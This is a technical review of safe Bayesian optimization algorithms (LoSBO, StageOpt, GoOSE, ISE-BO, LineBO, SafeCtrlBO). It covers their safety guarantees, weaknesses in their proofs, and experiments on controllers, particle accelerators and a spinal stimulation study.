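The proof takes one line. Since y is at most f(x) + E, and f falls by at most L·d(x, x′) between the two settings,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are right, so it has no δ. Neither the kernel nor β affects the safe set, so the kernel can be wrong and users can change β mid-run to speed up the search. In the example with L = 2 and E = 0.6, the single reading of 1.5 certifies every setting within 0.45 of the one measured.

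L is also a weaker thing to know than B. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use the fact that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B·√(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′)))

For the example's kernel, the right-hand side is at most B·d(x, x′), so a norm bound of B = 2 implies that L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a norm bound, because adding a small, fast ripple to the function can make its norm very large while barely changing its slope.

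In the same experiment, LoSBO with β = 2 made no unsafe trial. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.9%, against 82.5% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the true norm. LoSBO was also given an L computed from the true function. The tests with wrong assumptions changed the kernel and its length-scale, which can't make LoSBO unsafe, but they didn't change L or E, which can make it unsafe.

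Critics focus on the Lipschitz constant L and the noise bound E. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating the norm. That is fair if L has to be estimated from the data, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* expects it to come from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, which an engineer can at least consult. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding L isn't trivial and suggest a sensitivity analysis. E is easier to set for a sensor with a known range of error, but normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so with such noise the confidence band no longer holds with certainty.

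LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee that the search will explore the whole reachable set, because that proof relies on narrow intervals to certify new settings, and LoSBO certifies them only from single readings. In the six-setting example with L = 1, setting 2 has a true value of 1.5, and certifying a neighbour takes y − E ≥ 1. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 but a cautious user sets E = 0.7. The highest possible reading is 1.6, so y − E is at most 0.9 and the search stays at setting 2 forever. SafeOpt could get past it by averaging many readings. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but saw none in their experiments. They argue that users can tune β if the search is slow, but that wouldn't help in this example.

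In practice, E is set to twice the noise limit. If E equals the limit, a safe setting just above the threshold h can give a reading below h and trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms and makes the search more cautious. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB uses the same safe set without a grid.

### Sampling the noise or the function

Two later papers keep the band and change what it assumes. Tokmak and colleagues look at noise that the standard formulas don't cover, such as noise with heavy tails or noise that depends on the setting. They need only a model of the noise that a computer can sample from. At each trial, the program draws a number of simulated noise values and takes the largest magnitude, ε̄, as the limit for that reading. With their choice of probabilities and one function, this takes 71 draws for the first trial and 171 for the 200th. The multiplier is

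β = B + √(m/λ)·√(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²)

where m, which is always below 1, is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + λI)⁻¹.

The drawback is that the sum grows with every trial. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, λ = 0.01 and B = 2, the multiplier reaches roughly 30 after 100 trials, far above the 7 in the earlier calculation. So the method is worth using only where the noise makes the standard formula invalid. The paper doesn't prove in general that β grows slowly enough for the search to finish. The safety proof is also incomplete, because each noise limit may fail with probability 0.1, separately at every trial, and the proof doesn't show how these probabilities combine into the theorem's guarantee for the whole run.

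In one synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise, the new method stayed safe while the standard one made unsafe trials. However, the standard method used a noise scale R of 0.00001, when the real noise was up to 0.2 times a heavy-tailed variable. The test shows the danger of a wrong noise model but is weak evidence of how the standard formula performs with a reasonable R. The new method also made no unsafe trials while tuning two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 trials. In both tests, the norm was assumed to be known and equal to 1.

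*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* drops the norm bound. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a model that the user can sample from, for example a weighted sum of fixed basis functions with random weights. The method draws many such functions, adjusts each one to agree with the measurements up to simulated noise, and takes the lowest and highest values at every setting as the band. This can represent functions with jumps, which ordinary kernels handle badly. The standard theory requires 21,338 sampled functions for a grid of 1,000 settings. A refinement counts how many samples touch the edge of the band, and in the same example it needed 674 samples in the final band and 1,877 in total.

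The algorithm tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, and none of its 20 trials was unsafe. But its guarantee covers one trial at a time, with an allowed risk of 10% each, so the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 20 independent trials could reach 88%. The user still has to supply a prior, which in this experiment consisted of a Matérn kernel with a length-scale of 0.01 and normal weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. These choices are easier to picture than an RKHS norm, since the user can plot samples from the prior and check whether they resemble the machine's behavior. If the machine behaves unlike all of them, the guarantee fails just as it does with a wrong B, and the paper leaves robustness to such errors for later work.

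### The case for a fixed multiplier

Most hardware studies still use β = 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues write that these values often void the theoretical guarantees but may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour.

Choosing β directly is more defensible than its reputation suggests. The computed β depends on B, so a user who guesses B is also guessing β. In the experiments above, the correct multiplier kept 30% of the runs from starting, while β = 2 was unsafe in about 4% of runs on average, even with functions far larger than is typical under the GP prior. Users can also make the model itself more cautious by assuming short length-scales and large noise, as Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend.

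Nobody can know in advance whether a particular machine resembles the average function or the worst one, on which more than a quarter of the runs were unsafe. People usually tune a heuristic by trial and error, but here each adjustment could cause a crash. Fiedler and colleagues therefore regard SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier as a cautious form of ordinary Bayesian optimization that solves a different problem, and they decline to compare its performance with LoSBO's. Where a crash only means an unsuccessful run, they would use an algorithm designed to cope with crashes.

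The appropriate level of caution depends on how serious a failure would be. On a laboratory pendulum, β = 3 with a short length-scale is a sensible choice, and the researcher should report the multiplier and the number of unsafe trials, but not a value of δ. If a single failure could injure someone, a Lipschitz constant that an engineer can justify is better evidence of safety than any multiplier computed from a guessed norm.

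## StageOpt, GoOSE and information-based selection rules

With a cautious band, each certificate takes more trials, so it matters which settings an algorithm tries. SafeOpt always tries the expander or maximizer with the widest interval, which can waste trials in two ways. It may keep trying a setting at the edge of the safe set, as it did with setting 1 in the six-setting example, whether or not anything beyond that edge could beat the best setting found so far. It may also try a mediocre maximizer before a more promising one just because the mediocre one has a wider interval.

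StageOpt, GoOSE and ISE-BO certify settings as safe in essentially the same way as SafeOpt but differ in which certified setting they try next. The choice among them therefore affects how many trials a search needs much more than how safe each trial is.

### StageOpt expands first and optimizes afterwards

In their 2018 paper, Sui and colleagues split the run into two stages. In stage one, StageOpt ignores the maximizers and tries the expander with the widest interval on any safety function:

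xₜ = argmax over x in Gₜ of the largest wᵢ(x), for i = 1, …, q

In stage two, StageOpt runs SAFE-UCB on the objective. This greedy rule can get stuck because it never tries a poor setting just to expand the safe set, but StageOpt mostly avoids the problem by expanding the set before it starts to optimize. In theory, it switches to stage two when no expander has an interval wider than ε on any safety function. In the experiments, it switched once the safe set had not grown for 10 trials, and after 80 trials at the latest. The safe set can still grow in stage two, but this is unlikely.

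StageOpt separates expansion from optimization, so it doesn't compare the objective's confidence widths with those of the safety functions, and the objective's units don't matter during expansion. The safety functions still have to share a scale. Stage one doesn't need readings of the objective, which suits a clinic where doctors could first ask a patient only whether a stimulus is comfortable. Stage two can use any optimizer, and Sui and colleagues saw similar behaviour with two other common rules.

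StageOpt's expander test is stricter than SafeOpt-MC's, because a single setting must be able to certify a new one on every constraint. Suppose L = 1 and a new setting lies one unit from both A and B. Setting A has a clearance of 1.5 and a spare torque of 0.5, and B has the reverse. A's clearance and B's torque together certify the new setting. But once the upper bounds show that A's torque and B's clearance are below 1, neither setting counts as an expander, and StageOpt may stop trying both before it has enough evidence to certify the new one. The StageOpt paper's proof is written for one safety function and doesn't deal with this case.

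Each stage has its own theorem. The first gives the same guarantees of safety and full expansion as the SafeOpt-MC theorem. The formula for t* is also the same, except that γ is based on only the q safety readings per trial, because expansion does not use the objective.

The second theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, stage two finds a value within ζ of the best in the safe set after Y trials, where Y is the smallest number with

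(4√2/√Y)·(B√γ + σ√(2γ(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ

The left-hand side bounds the average regret over Y trials. If that average is at most ζ, at least one trial has regret of at most ζ, though the theorem doesn't identify which one. With B = 2, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.1, ζ = 0.1 and γ held at 10, the formula gives about 200,000 trials, so this bound is no more useful for planning than SafeOpt's t*. Both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

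The multiplier printed in the paper is also too small for low noise, because it uses the Chowdhury–Gopalan formula without the rescaling that a GP noise variance below 1 requires. With the same numbers it gives 2.5 instead of 7.2, so the theorem doesn't justify the resulting band.

### StageOpt on synthetic functions

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over the unit square, divided into a 25 × 25 grid. The three scenarios had one safety function, three safety functions with different length-scales, and one safety function with preferences instead of numerical readings of the objective. In each scenario, they drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions and started from 10 random safe seeds for each, giving 300 runs of 100 trials per algorithm.

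StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt reached good settings sooner, but the advantage was modest. The algorithms behaved much alike for the first 40 trials, which the graphs omit, and the paper describes their performance with a single safety function as similar.

The safety functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude. Unless the confidence widths are rescaled, SafeOpt then selects points mainly by uncertainty about the objective, and its estimates of the safety functions improve slowly. Some of StageOpt's advantage may therefore come from the difference in scale alone.

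### What one patient can show

The spinal cord stimulation study used the preference version of StageOpt. A person can often say which of two grips felt better without being able to score either. In this version, the algorithm learns from comparisons between the current pattern and the previous one, and a common assumption is that

P(x beats y) = 1/(1 + exp(f(y) − f(x)))

When two patterns differ by 1 in f, the better one wins about 73% of the time. The safety functions are still measured numerically, because the safety guarantee depends on those measurements. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of stimulation frequencies and amplitudes.

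The patient's physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region between trials 300 and 400. If the 564 trials were spread evenly over the ten weeks, that was between the fifth and seventh weeks. Soon afterwards, the patterns the algorithm chose outperformed the physicians' best choice.

This timing fits StageOpt, which should improve quickly once expansion ends, but it fits recovery after about seven weeks of gripping practice equally well. Retesting the physicians' pattern against StageOpt's at the end, in random order and without telling the patient which was active, would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

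The 564 safe trials are also weaker evidence of safety than their number suggests, because neighbouring patterns have similar effects and so the trials weren't independent. Independent trials would put the risk per trial below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The study had only one run, and one safe run is consistent, at the same confidence level, with a failure probability per run as high as 95%. The study does show that a person can complete such a search, and that a safe set can grow over hundreds of trials on a human body without an unsafe pattern.

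### GoOSE learns about safety only when it has to

StageOpt certifies every setting it can as safe before it optimizes, which wastes trials if the best setting lies well inside the safe set. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on for any optimizer. The optimizer suggests settings without considering safety, and GoOSE checks each one.

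To do this, GoOSE keeps two sets. From a set S of settings, the pessimistic rule adds every x for which some z in S has

ℓ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0

and the optimistic rule adds every x for which some z in S has

u(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0

GoOSE's pessimistic set contains the settings certified as safe, and its optimistic set also contains those that further trials might still certify. GoOSE builds each set by repeating a rule until it adds no more settings. Repeating the pessimistic rule lets GoOSE certify a chain of neighbouring settings in a single round.

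A run then goes as follows:

1. The optimizer suggests a setting from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE lets the optimizer try it.
3. If not, GoOSE picks an uncertified setting on the way to the suggestion, finds the certified settings that might certify it, and tries the one with the widest interval. It never tries a setting whose interval is already narrower than ε.
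4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until it has certified the suggestion or the suggestion drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case, the optimizer has to suggest something else.

The user chooses the priority function that determines which settings GoOSE treats as on the way to the suggestion. Turchetta and colleagues use the length of the shortest path to the suggestion through the optimistic set. If every setting has the same priority, GoOSE goes back to uncertainty sampling along the whole boundary.

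In the third row of the six-setting table, SafeOpt tried setting 1, whose interval was [0.3, 1.1]. With ε = 0.25, GoOSE can keep setting 0 in the optimistic set only if the upper bound at setting 1 is at least 1.25, so it drops setting 0. It drops setting 5 for the same reason, and GP-UCB tries setting 3. If the upper bound at setting 1 were 1.4, setting 0 would stay in the optimistic set, but GoOSE would try setting 1 only if GP-UCB suggested setting 0. GP-UCB wouldn't suggest setting 0, because its upper bound is 1.5 and the upper bound at setting 3 is 2.2.

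GoOSE also avoids getting stuck the way SAFE-UCB does. In the altered example, setting 0 is worth 2.1 and setting 1 is worth 1.2. The upper bound at setting 0 can't fall below 2.1, while the upper bound at setting 3 falls towards 1.9, so GP-UCB eventually suggests setting 0. With ε = 0.1, GoOSE then tries setting 1 until the lower bound there reaches 1.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, for any priority function, all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and GoOSE needs at most about as many expansion trials as SafeOpt's t*. After those trials, the optimizer behaves as if it had been given the safe set at the start. A no-regret optimizer therefore stays no-regret against the best setting in the reachable set for ε. The expansion trials add a fixed loss to the total, however long the run.

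### How much GoOSE saves

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, using GP-UCB as its optimizer, with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one parameter, each on 200 points, and 10 of two parameters, each on a 25 × 25 grid. They set β to 3 and certified settings with the confidence intervals alone. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than theirs, and the gap was larger with two parameters because the safe set's boundary then has more settings that can't be the best one.

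This design suits GoOSE very well. The objective was also the safety function, so any setting near the safety boundary had a value close to the threshold, the worst possible for a safe trial. The measure was average regret, which counts every expansion trial as a loss. GoOSE's advantage should be smaller if the engineer only wants a good final setting.

GoOSE also applies to a robot that moves between neighbouring places and must certify that each step towards a goal is safe. In one simulation, a Mars rover had to avoid slopes above 25 degrees on maps taken from terrain models of 16 sites. To find a first safe path, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as an earlier method that explores everywhere, and SEO, a goal-directed competitor, needed 38%. The path cost of exploration was 0.7% of the earlier method's for SEO and 12.7% for GoOSE. SEO took more than five times as long as the earlier method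 to compute each step, while GoOSE took 38% as long. SEO is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

GoOSE's sample savings depend on good suggestions, and *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports that it doesn't always need fewer samples than SafeOpt. If the prior is the same everywhere, GP-UCB may suggest a poor setting far from the safe set. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and β = 3, every setting far from the data has an upper bound of 3, higher than that of a well-measured setting worth 1.9. GoOSE then expands towards the suggested setting, typically until the uncertainty throughout the safe set falls to ε. In a large search space, this can stall progress for many rounds.

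### Choosing trials by the information they give

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all use the width of an interval as a stand-in for what a trial would teach. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, calculate the information directly. For any setting z, the GP gives a probability that z is unsafe. The entropy H(z) of this yes-or-no question measures the remaining doubt. It is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when safe and unsafe are equally likely, and zero when the answer is certain. Their rule, ISE, tries the certified setting x with the largest

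α_ISE(x) = max over z in D of [ H(z) − expected H(z) after a trial at x ]

The expectation has no exact formula, so they replace the entropy with a close approximation that allows one:

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2))

In the earlier example with one trial at x = 0, the setting z = 1 has a 16% chance of being unsafe and an entropy of 0.43. The approximation gives the same entropy to two decimals. Another trial at x = 0 would lower the entropy by 0.005 on average, while a trial at x = 0.5 would lower it by 0.16. ISE therefore moves to the edge of the safe set without having to define expanders.

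The entropy reduction also depends on the noise. If the noise variance at x = 0.5 were 1 instead of 0.1, a trial there would lower the entropy by only 0.04. The confidence interval at x = 0.5 would be equally wide in both cases, so SafeOpt's rule would treat them alike.

ISE doesn't need a grid. SafeOpt has to compare certified settings with a list of uncertified ones to find expanders, whereas α_ISE is a smooth function of x and z that a numerical optimizer can maximize over continuous parameters. The search has twice as many variables as there are parameters, and the optimizer can miss the maximum. A poor choice of x yields less information but is still safe as long as x lies in the safe set.

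### Adding the search for the best setting

ISE only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, combines it with max-value entropy search (MES), an existing rule that tries the setting expected to reveal most about the highest value of f. The combined algorithm, ISE-BO, tries

xₜ = argmax over x in Sₜ of max{ α_ISE(x), α_MES(x) }

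Both terms are amounts of information, so the algorithm can compare them without a tuning weight, although according to the 2024 preprint the comparison works best when f and the safety function are on the same scale.

Either term can stall when used alone. MES stops sampling the edge of the safe set once the best value is unlikely to be there, and keeps sampling the interior even if a better region lies just beyond an edge where f is low. ISE samples the edge until the set can't grow, then reduces the uncertainty there to very low values before it samples the interior, where the best setting may lie.

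The 2022 paper proves that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty everywhere in it eventually vanishes. This result is only informative in the limit: with a noise variance of 0.1 and predicted values of at most 1, its formula gives more than 10²⁰ trials to bring every standard deviation down to 0.1. The preprint of the journal paper proves that ISE-BO finds the best reachable value, but only for a finite set of settings and a simplified form of MES. Neither result covers continuous search, the method's main attraction.

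### What the information-based experiments found

Bottero and colleagues first compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage on 100 random functions of two parameters, with 100 trials each. ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. It did about as well as Berkenkamp and colleagues' test, which uses hypothetical measurements to find expanders. On a simulated cart pole with three controller gains, ISE and StageOpt performed equally well.

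The gain was clearest on a function where no single Lipschitz constant works well, f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05. Its slope is 7.4 at x = −2 but only 0.05 at x = 3. With a constant large enough for x = −2, even a noiseless trial at x = 3 would certify only settings within 0.014 of it as safe. With too small a constant, almost every setting counts as an expander, and StageOpt spends trials on the left, where there is nothing more to learn about safety.

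In the preprint, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well on 50 random functions of two parameters, both when f was its own safety function and when the objective and safety functions were independent. MES restricted to the safe set performed similarly in the first case but very badly in the second, as expected from the argument about stalling. ISE-BO and SafeOpt also performed about equally well on a simulated Furuta pendulum with two gains. The preprint's abstract claims "improved data-efficiency", while the journal version's claims only data-efficiency, which fits these results better.

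ISE-BO did better in two other tests. In one, the function had a narrow passage where its value was barely above the threshold, and the best setting lay beyond it. SafeOpt crossed the passage quickly only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. The other test used four and six parameters, with more noise in one half of the space than in the other. ISE-BO expanded through the quieter half, while the rules based only on variance sampled both halves about equally and stayed closer to the start.

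The preprint also reports the average share of unsafe trials, which was 0.001 for both ISE-BO and SafeOpt, 0.004 for MES inside the safe set and 0.379 for unrestricted MES. These must be fractions, although the table calls them percentages, because unrestricted search on functions that are negative about half the time can't be unsafe in only 0.4% of trials. ISE-BO therefore made about one unsafe trial in 1,000, or one in every ten runs of 100 trials. The 2022 experiments used β = 2, which Bottero and colleagues say gives safety per trial, not over the whole run.

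### Which rule for which problem

For problems with two or three parameters and the same noise level everywhere, there is little evidence for preferring one rule over another. ISE-BO tied with SafeOpt, ISE tied with the Lipschitz-free expander test, and StageOpt's lead was small. SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant and with rescaled widths is a reasonable default for these problems, and it has been used the most on hardware.

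StageOpt makes sense when safety and performance come from different measurements, or when the first weeks of a study can be devoted entirely to safety. It is a poor choice when the number of trials is uncertain, because a run may end before the algorithm has started looking for a good setting. SafeOpt and ISE-BO divide their trials between safety and performance from the start.

GoOSE suits problems where trials must be kept few and the boundary of the safe set is long and unpromising, as in its two-parameter tests, or where a goal is known in advance, as for the rover. It needs a prior that steers the optimizer towards plausible settings. On the precision motion stage, GoOSE was faster but less accurate than grid-free SafeOpt. That may still be a good tradeoff where trials are easy to run and the computer is slow.

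The evidence for information-based rules is strongest when the noise or the slope of the safety function varies across the search space. Few engineers know in advance that their problem has either property, though repeated readings at a few settings certified as safe would reveal uneven noise with little effort.

None of the papers that introduced these rules compares all of them, and most of the tests use functions drawn from the same GP that the algorithms assume. The number of parameters may matter more than the choice of rule, because SafeOpt's grid soon becomes too large to search as parameters are added. ISE worked directly on a test function with five parameters. For problems with nine and ten parameters, Bottero and colleagues searched along one random line at a time.

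## LineBO and the search over many parameters

SafeOpt works through a list of all candidate settings, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 settings and six give about 15.6 billion. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each of those 15.6 billion settings would take 250 gigabytes per safety function. The search for expanders could involve 6 × 10¹⁹ pairs of certified and uncertified settings in a single round, which would take almost 2,000 years to check at a billion pairs per second.

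A coarser grid cuts the computation but can stop the search. Each of the quadrotor's gains ranged over 14 length-scales, so five evenly spaced values would lie 3.5 length-scales apart. A trial would then give almost no information about neighbouring settings and couldn't certify them as safe. Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical above about three parameters.

### One line at a time

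Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoid the large grid by never searching the whole space at once. Their algorithm, LineBO, works as follows:

1. Start from a setting known to be safe.
2. Choose a direction and take the line through the current best setting in that direction, as far as the edges of D.
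3. Run Bayesian optimization on that line alone. Stop when the best setting's lower bound is within ε of the highest upper bound on the line.
4. Make that setting the current best and return to step 2.

The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt in step 3. A grid of 50 points on each line is small enough for SafeOpt to search easily, and a run over 100 lines covers only 5,000 settings, regardless of the number of parameters. Finding expanders is also simple, because the safe set on a line is an interval and only its two ends can be expanders.

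All the lines share one GP, so readings from earlier lines narrow the confidence band wherever a new line passes close to them. The computation needed to update the GP grows with the square of the number of readings, which becomes a limit after a few thousand trials.

Kirschner and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the direction. Random directions are the basis of their proofs. Coordinate directions change one parameter at a time and did well on many benchmarks, possibly because the test functions are symmetrical. Descent directions follow an estimate of the slope. To get one, the program draws a random function from the GP, takes a small step along that function's gradient at the current setting and runs a trial there. After 2d such trials, where d is the number of parameters, it uses the gradient of the GP's mean as the direction. With 40 parameters, it runs 80 trials before it starts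 searching along the line.

### What the proofs cover

The first convergence result concerns the whole space and needs a smooth kernel, a bounded RKHS norm and uniformly random directions. After K lines, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from the best value is at most of the order of

(ln(1/δ)/K)^(2/(dₑ − 1)) + ε

Here dₑ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which f changes. Near a smooth optimum, the settings where f is within τ of its best value fill a ball whose radius grows like √τ, and the bound follows from the chance that a random line hits that ball. To halve the first term, the search needs 1.4 times as many lines if dₑ is 2, 5.7 times as many if it is 6, and about 740,000 times as many if it is 40. The bound is therefore useful only when f depends on few directions. This happens on accelerators, where some parameters duplicate the effect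 of others. LineBO can be run without knowing dₑ in advance.

The second result is local and much more encouraging. Suppose the search stays in a region around an optimum where f curves downwards in every direction, and let c be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Then

expected shortfall after K lines ≤ c·d·ε + (1 − 1/(c·d))ᴷ × initial shortfall

With c = 5 and 10 parameters, each line removes on average at least 2% of the remaining shortfall, so 114 lines reduce the second term tenfold. With 40 parameters, the same reduction takes about 460 lines. The number of lines grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not exponentially, because the squared slope along a random direction is on average 1/d of the squared length of the full gradient. However, errors on individual lines add up, so with 10 parameters the final error can be 50 times the accuracy ε of each line search.

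Neither result includes a safety constraint. For SafeLineBO, Kirschner and colleagues rely on SafeOpt's guarantee on each line, under SafeOpt's usual assumptions. If all lines share one GP and its confidence band is valid, the whole run is safe. They also allow a separate GP for each line to save time, but the user would then have to divide δ among the lines.

As printed, the procedure for choosing descent directions runs its 2d small steps without checking that they lie in the safe set, so SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't cover those trials.

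The safety requirement can also keep SafeLineBO from reaching settings that SafeOpt would reach. Suppose the safe set is shaped like a U, with the seed at the top of the left arm and the best setting at the top of the right arm. The straight line between them crosses the unsafe gap, so SafeOpt run along that line can't certify a way across. The search would have to go down the left arm and around the bend, but if the settings there are worse than the seed, LineBO keeps returning to the seed and drawing new lines through it. SafeOpt on a grid would expand around the bend. This failure can't happen if the safe set is convex, because the straight path from the seed to the optimum is then safe. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the limitation may be mild in practice, particularly if no constraint is close to the optimum.

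### Benchmarks and particle accelerators

The synthetic tests used functions of 2, 6 and 10 parameters, with a minimum allowed function value as the safety constraint. The safe versions of LineBO had clearly less regret than SafeOpt on the functions of 2 parameters, and clearly less than SafeOpt's swarm version on those of 6 and 10. On a 10-parameter problem without constraints, LineBO took about a tenth of the time that full GP-UCB needed to choose a trial.

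The main experiment was on SwissFEL, a Swiss machine that accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune it to raise the pulse energy. Experts selected groups of 5 to 40 parameters, and each trial averaged 10 readings at 25 per second. Kirschner and colleagues detuned the machine by hand, then compared LineBO with descent directions against Nelder–Mead, a common direct-search method, running each twice from the same starting point. LineBO improved faster and reached a higher energy. One solution, found after 600 trials in about 15 minutes, beat the previous expert setting.

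SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above its threshold, and in this case it also converged faster than the unrestricted version because it had less space to search. However, the threshold only set a minimum on pulse energy, the quantity being optimized. The experiment did not constrain electron loss, which can damage the magnets, because the loss monitors weren't usable at the time. It therefore shows that the method can tune many parameters without a large drop in performance, but it doesn't test whether the method can avoid damage.

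*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný et al., 2022) later covered constraints on beam losses. Kirschner and colleagues tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints on SwissFEL and on HIPA, a proton accelerator with a beam power of 1.3 megawatts. On HIPA, exceeding the limit of a single loss monitor triggers the safety system and stops the beam. They describe the results on both machines as promising.

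This version first runs a few trials in a small ball around the current best setting, choosing settings with high upper bounds from those certified as safe. Requiring certification for these trials closes the gap in the earlier descent procedure. The next line points from the old best setting to the new one. Every trial on the line must also stay within a fixed distance of the current best setting, a tenth of each parameter's range in the main variant, because the feedback systems that stabilize the beam may not follow abrupt changes.

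The safe set requires every constraint to stay below its limit by a margin τ, because the GP predicts the average loss at a setting and a single noisy reading above the limit can shut the machine down. The paper's confidence bound covers one constraint at a time, so to keep the total failure probability at 5% across 224 constraints, the user would have to set δ to about 0.0002 for each.

Searching along lines also lets operators check the model. During the run, the program plots the readings and the predicted function and safe interval on the current line. In a synthetic example, Kirschner and colleagues show that length-scales of 0.1 and 0.2 give usable safe intervals, while 0.5 gives a wrong one at the first evaluation and then leads to an unsafe trial. An expert who saw that plot could shorten the length-scale before the next trial. Such adjustments guard against a wrong kernel, though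 SafeOpt's proof doesn't cover them.

### Searching the whole space without a grid

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) replaces the grid with a moving set of candidate settings, called particles. Each particle is pulled toward the best settings that it and the others have found. Running the swarm on the real machine would take far too many trials, so the particles move only inside the GP model, and SafeOpt's selection rule picks one of them for the next trial. Duivenvoorden and colleagues used the method to tune an adaptive controller on a quadrotor.

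They say that the method keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee for the settings it tries, but Fiedler and colleagues call that guarantee heuristic. The safety check doesn't need a grid, because it uses only the GP's lower bound at the particle. However, the proof that the search finds the best reachable setting certainly no longer holds, because the particles can miss the most uncertain expander or maximizer.

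LoS-GP-UCB, from Fiedler and colleagues, takes its safe set from LoSBO, which certifies settings as safe using a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit. Each trial certifies a ball around the setting tried, so the safe set is a union of balls. The algorithm searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound, using a gradient method started from several points, then tries the best setting found in any ball. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. The algorithm keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee.

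But it drops the expanders and maximizers, so it can get stuck as SAFE-UCB does, and it has no proof of exploration. With one parameter, it did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the computed multiplier. With 2, 6 and 10 parameters, Fiedler and colleagues compared it only with random search, which is a weak baseline.

Searching over many parameters is still difficult without a grid. In the earlier LoSBO example, one reading certified every setting within 0.45 of the one tried. A ball of that radius covers 64% of a unit square but only 0.09% of a unit cube in 10 dimensions. A search over many parameters can therefore certify only a tiny fraction of the space, which favours methods that follow a path towards better settings over those that expand in every direction.

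### Too many trials for a slow machine

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, object that LineBO often needs hundreds of trials, sometimes more than a thousand. That many trials is practical at SwissFEL, where a measurement takes less than a second and 600 trials took 15 minutes. But a controller trial can take several minutes and causes wear. At five minutes each, 600 trials would take 50 hours. LineBO's structure supports the objection, since finding a descent direction for six gains takes 12 trials. If each line search takes another 10, a budget of 100 trials covers four lines.

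SafeCtrlBO changes the kernel to learn more from each trial. An ordinary squared-exponential kernel multiplies one factor per parameter, so two settings must be close in every parameter to be strongly related. An additive kernel also includes sums of these factors. The full version for six controller gains adds up every factor, every product of two factors, and so on up to the product of all six, which makes 63 terms.

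For two settings that agree in five gains and differ by three length-scales in the sixth, the ordinary kernel gives a correlation of 0.01. The full additive kernel, scaled to a maximum of 1, gives 0.50, and a kernel made of single factors alone would give 0.84. With an additive kernel, a trial can therefore help to certify settings much further away, but this is a gain only if the function has additive structure. If raising either of two gains is harmless but raising both makes the motor unstable, a kernel made of single factors can't represent the danger. The full kernel can, but safety still depends on a norm bound that holds for this kernel.

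SafeCtrlBO also simplifies expansion of the safe set. It tries the most uncertain setting on the set's boundary, where a lower bound equals its threshold, then switches to SAFE-UCB after a fixed number of trials. In a test that tuned six gains on a motor, this cut the time to choose a trial from about 48 seconds to 28.

Wang and colleagues prove that both stages finish, but their theorems guarantee less than SafeOpt's. The number of expansion trials grows like (β√d/ε)ᵈ, so with six gains, halving ε multiplies it by 64. The first theorem guarantees coverage only of the safe set the algorithm has when the uncertainty on its boundary is small, so it doesn't show that the search reaches everything SafeOpt could reach. The second theorem takes the information gain to grow like ln T, the rate the paper gives for linear functions, although the full kernel still contains the ordinary product of six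 factors.

In synthetic tests with 150 or 200 trials, SafeCtrlBO and a swarm version of StageOpt had lower regret than LineBO. None of the safe methods made an unsafe trial, while an unrestricted method made 12,557 unsafe trials out of 20,000 on the 10-parameter function. Wang and colleagues ran LineBO with default parameters but chose the parameters of SafeCtrlBO and the swarm methods by hand, which probably explains part of the gap in regret. The rest fits the objection, since the budgets were well below the 400 to 1,000 trials that Wang and colleagues cite from the LineBO paper.

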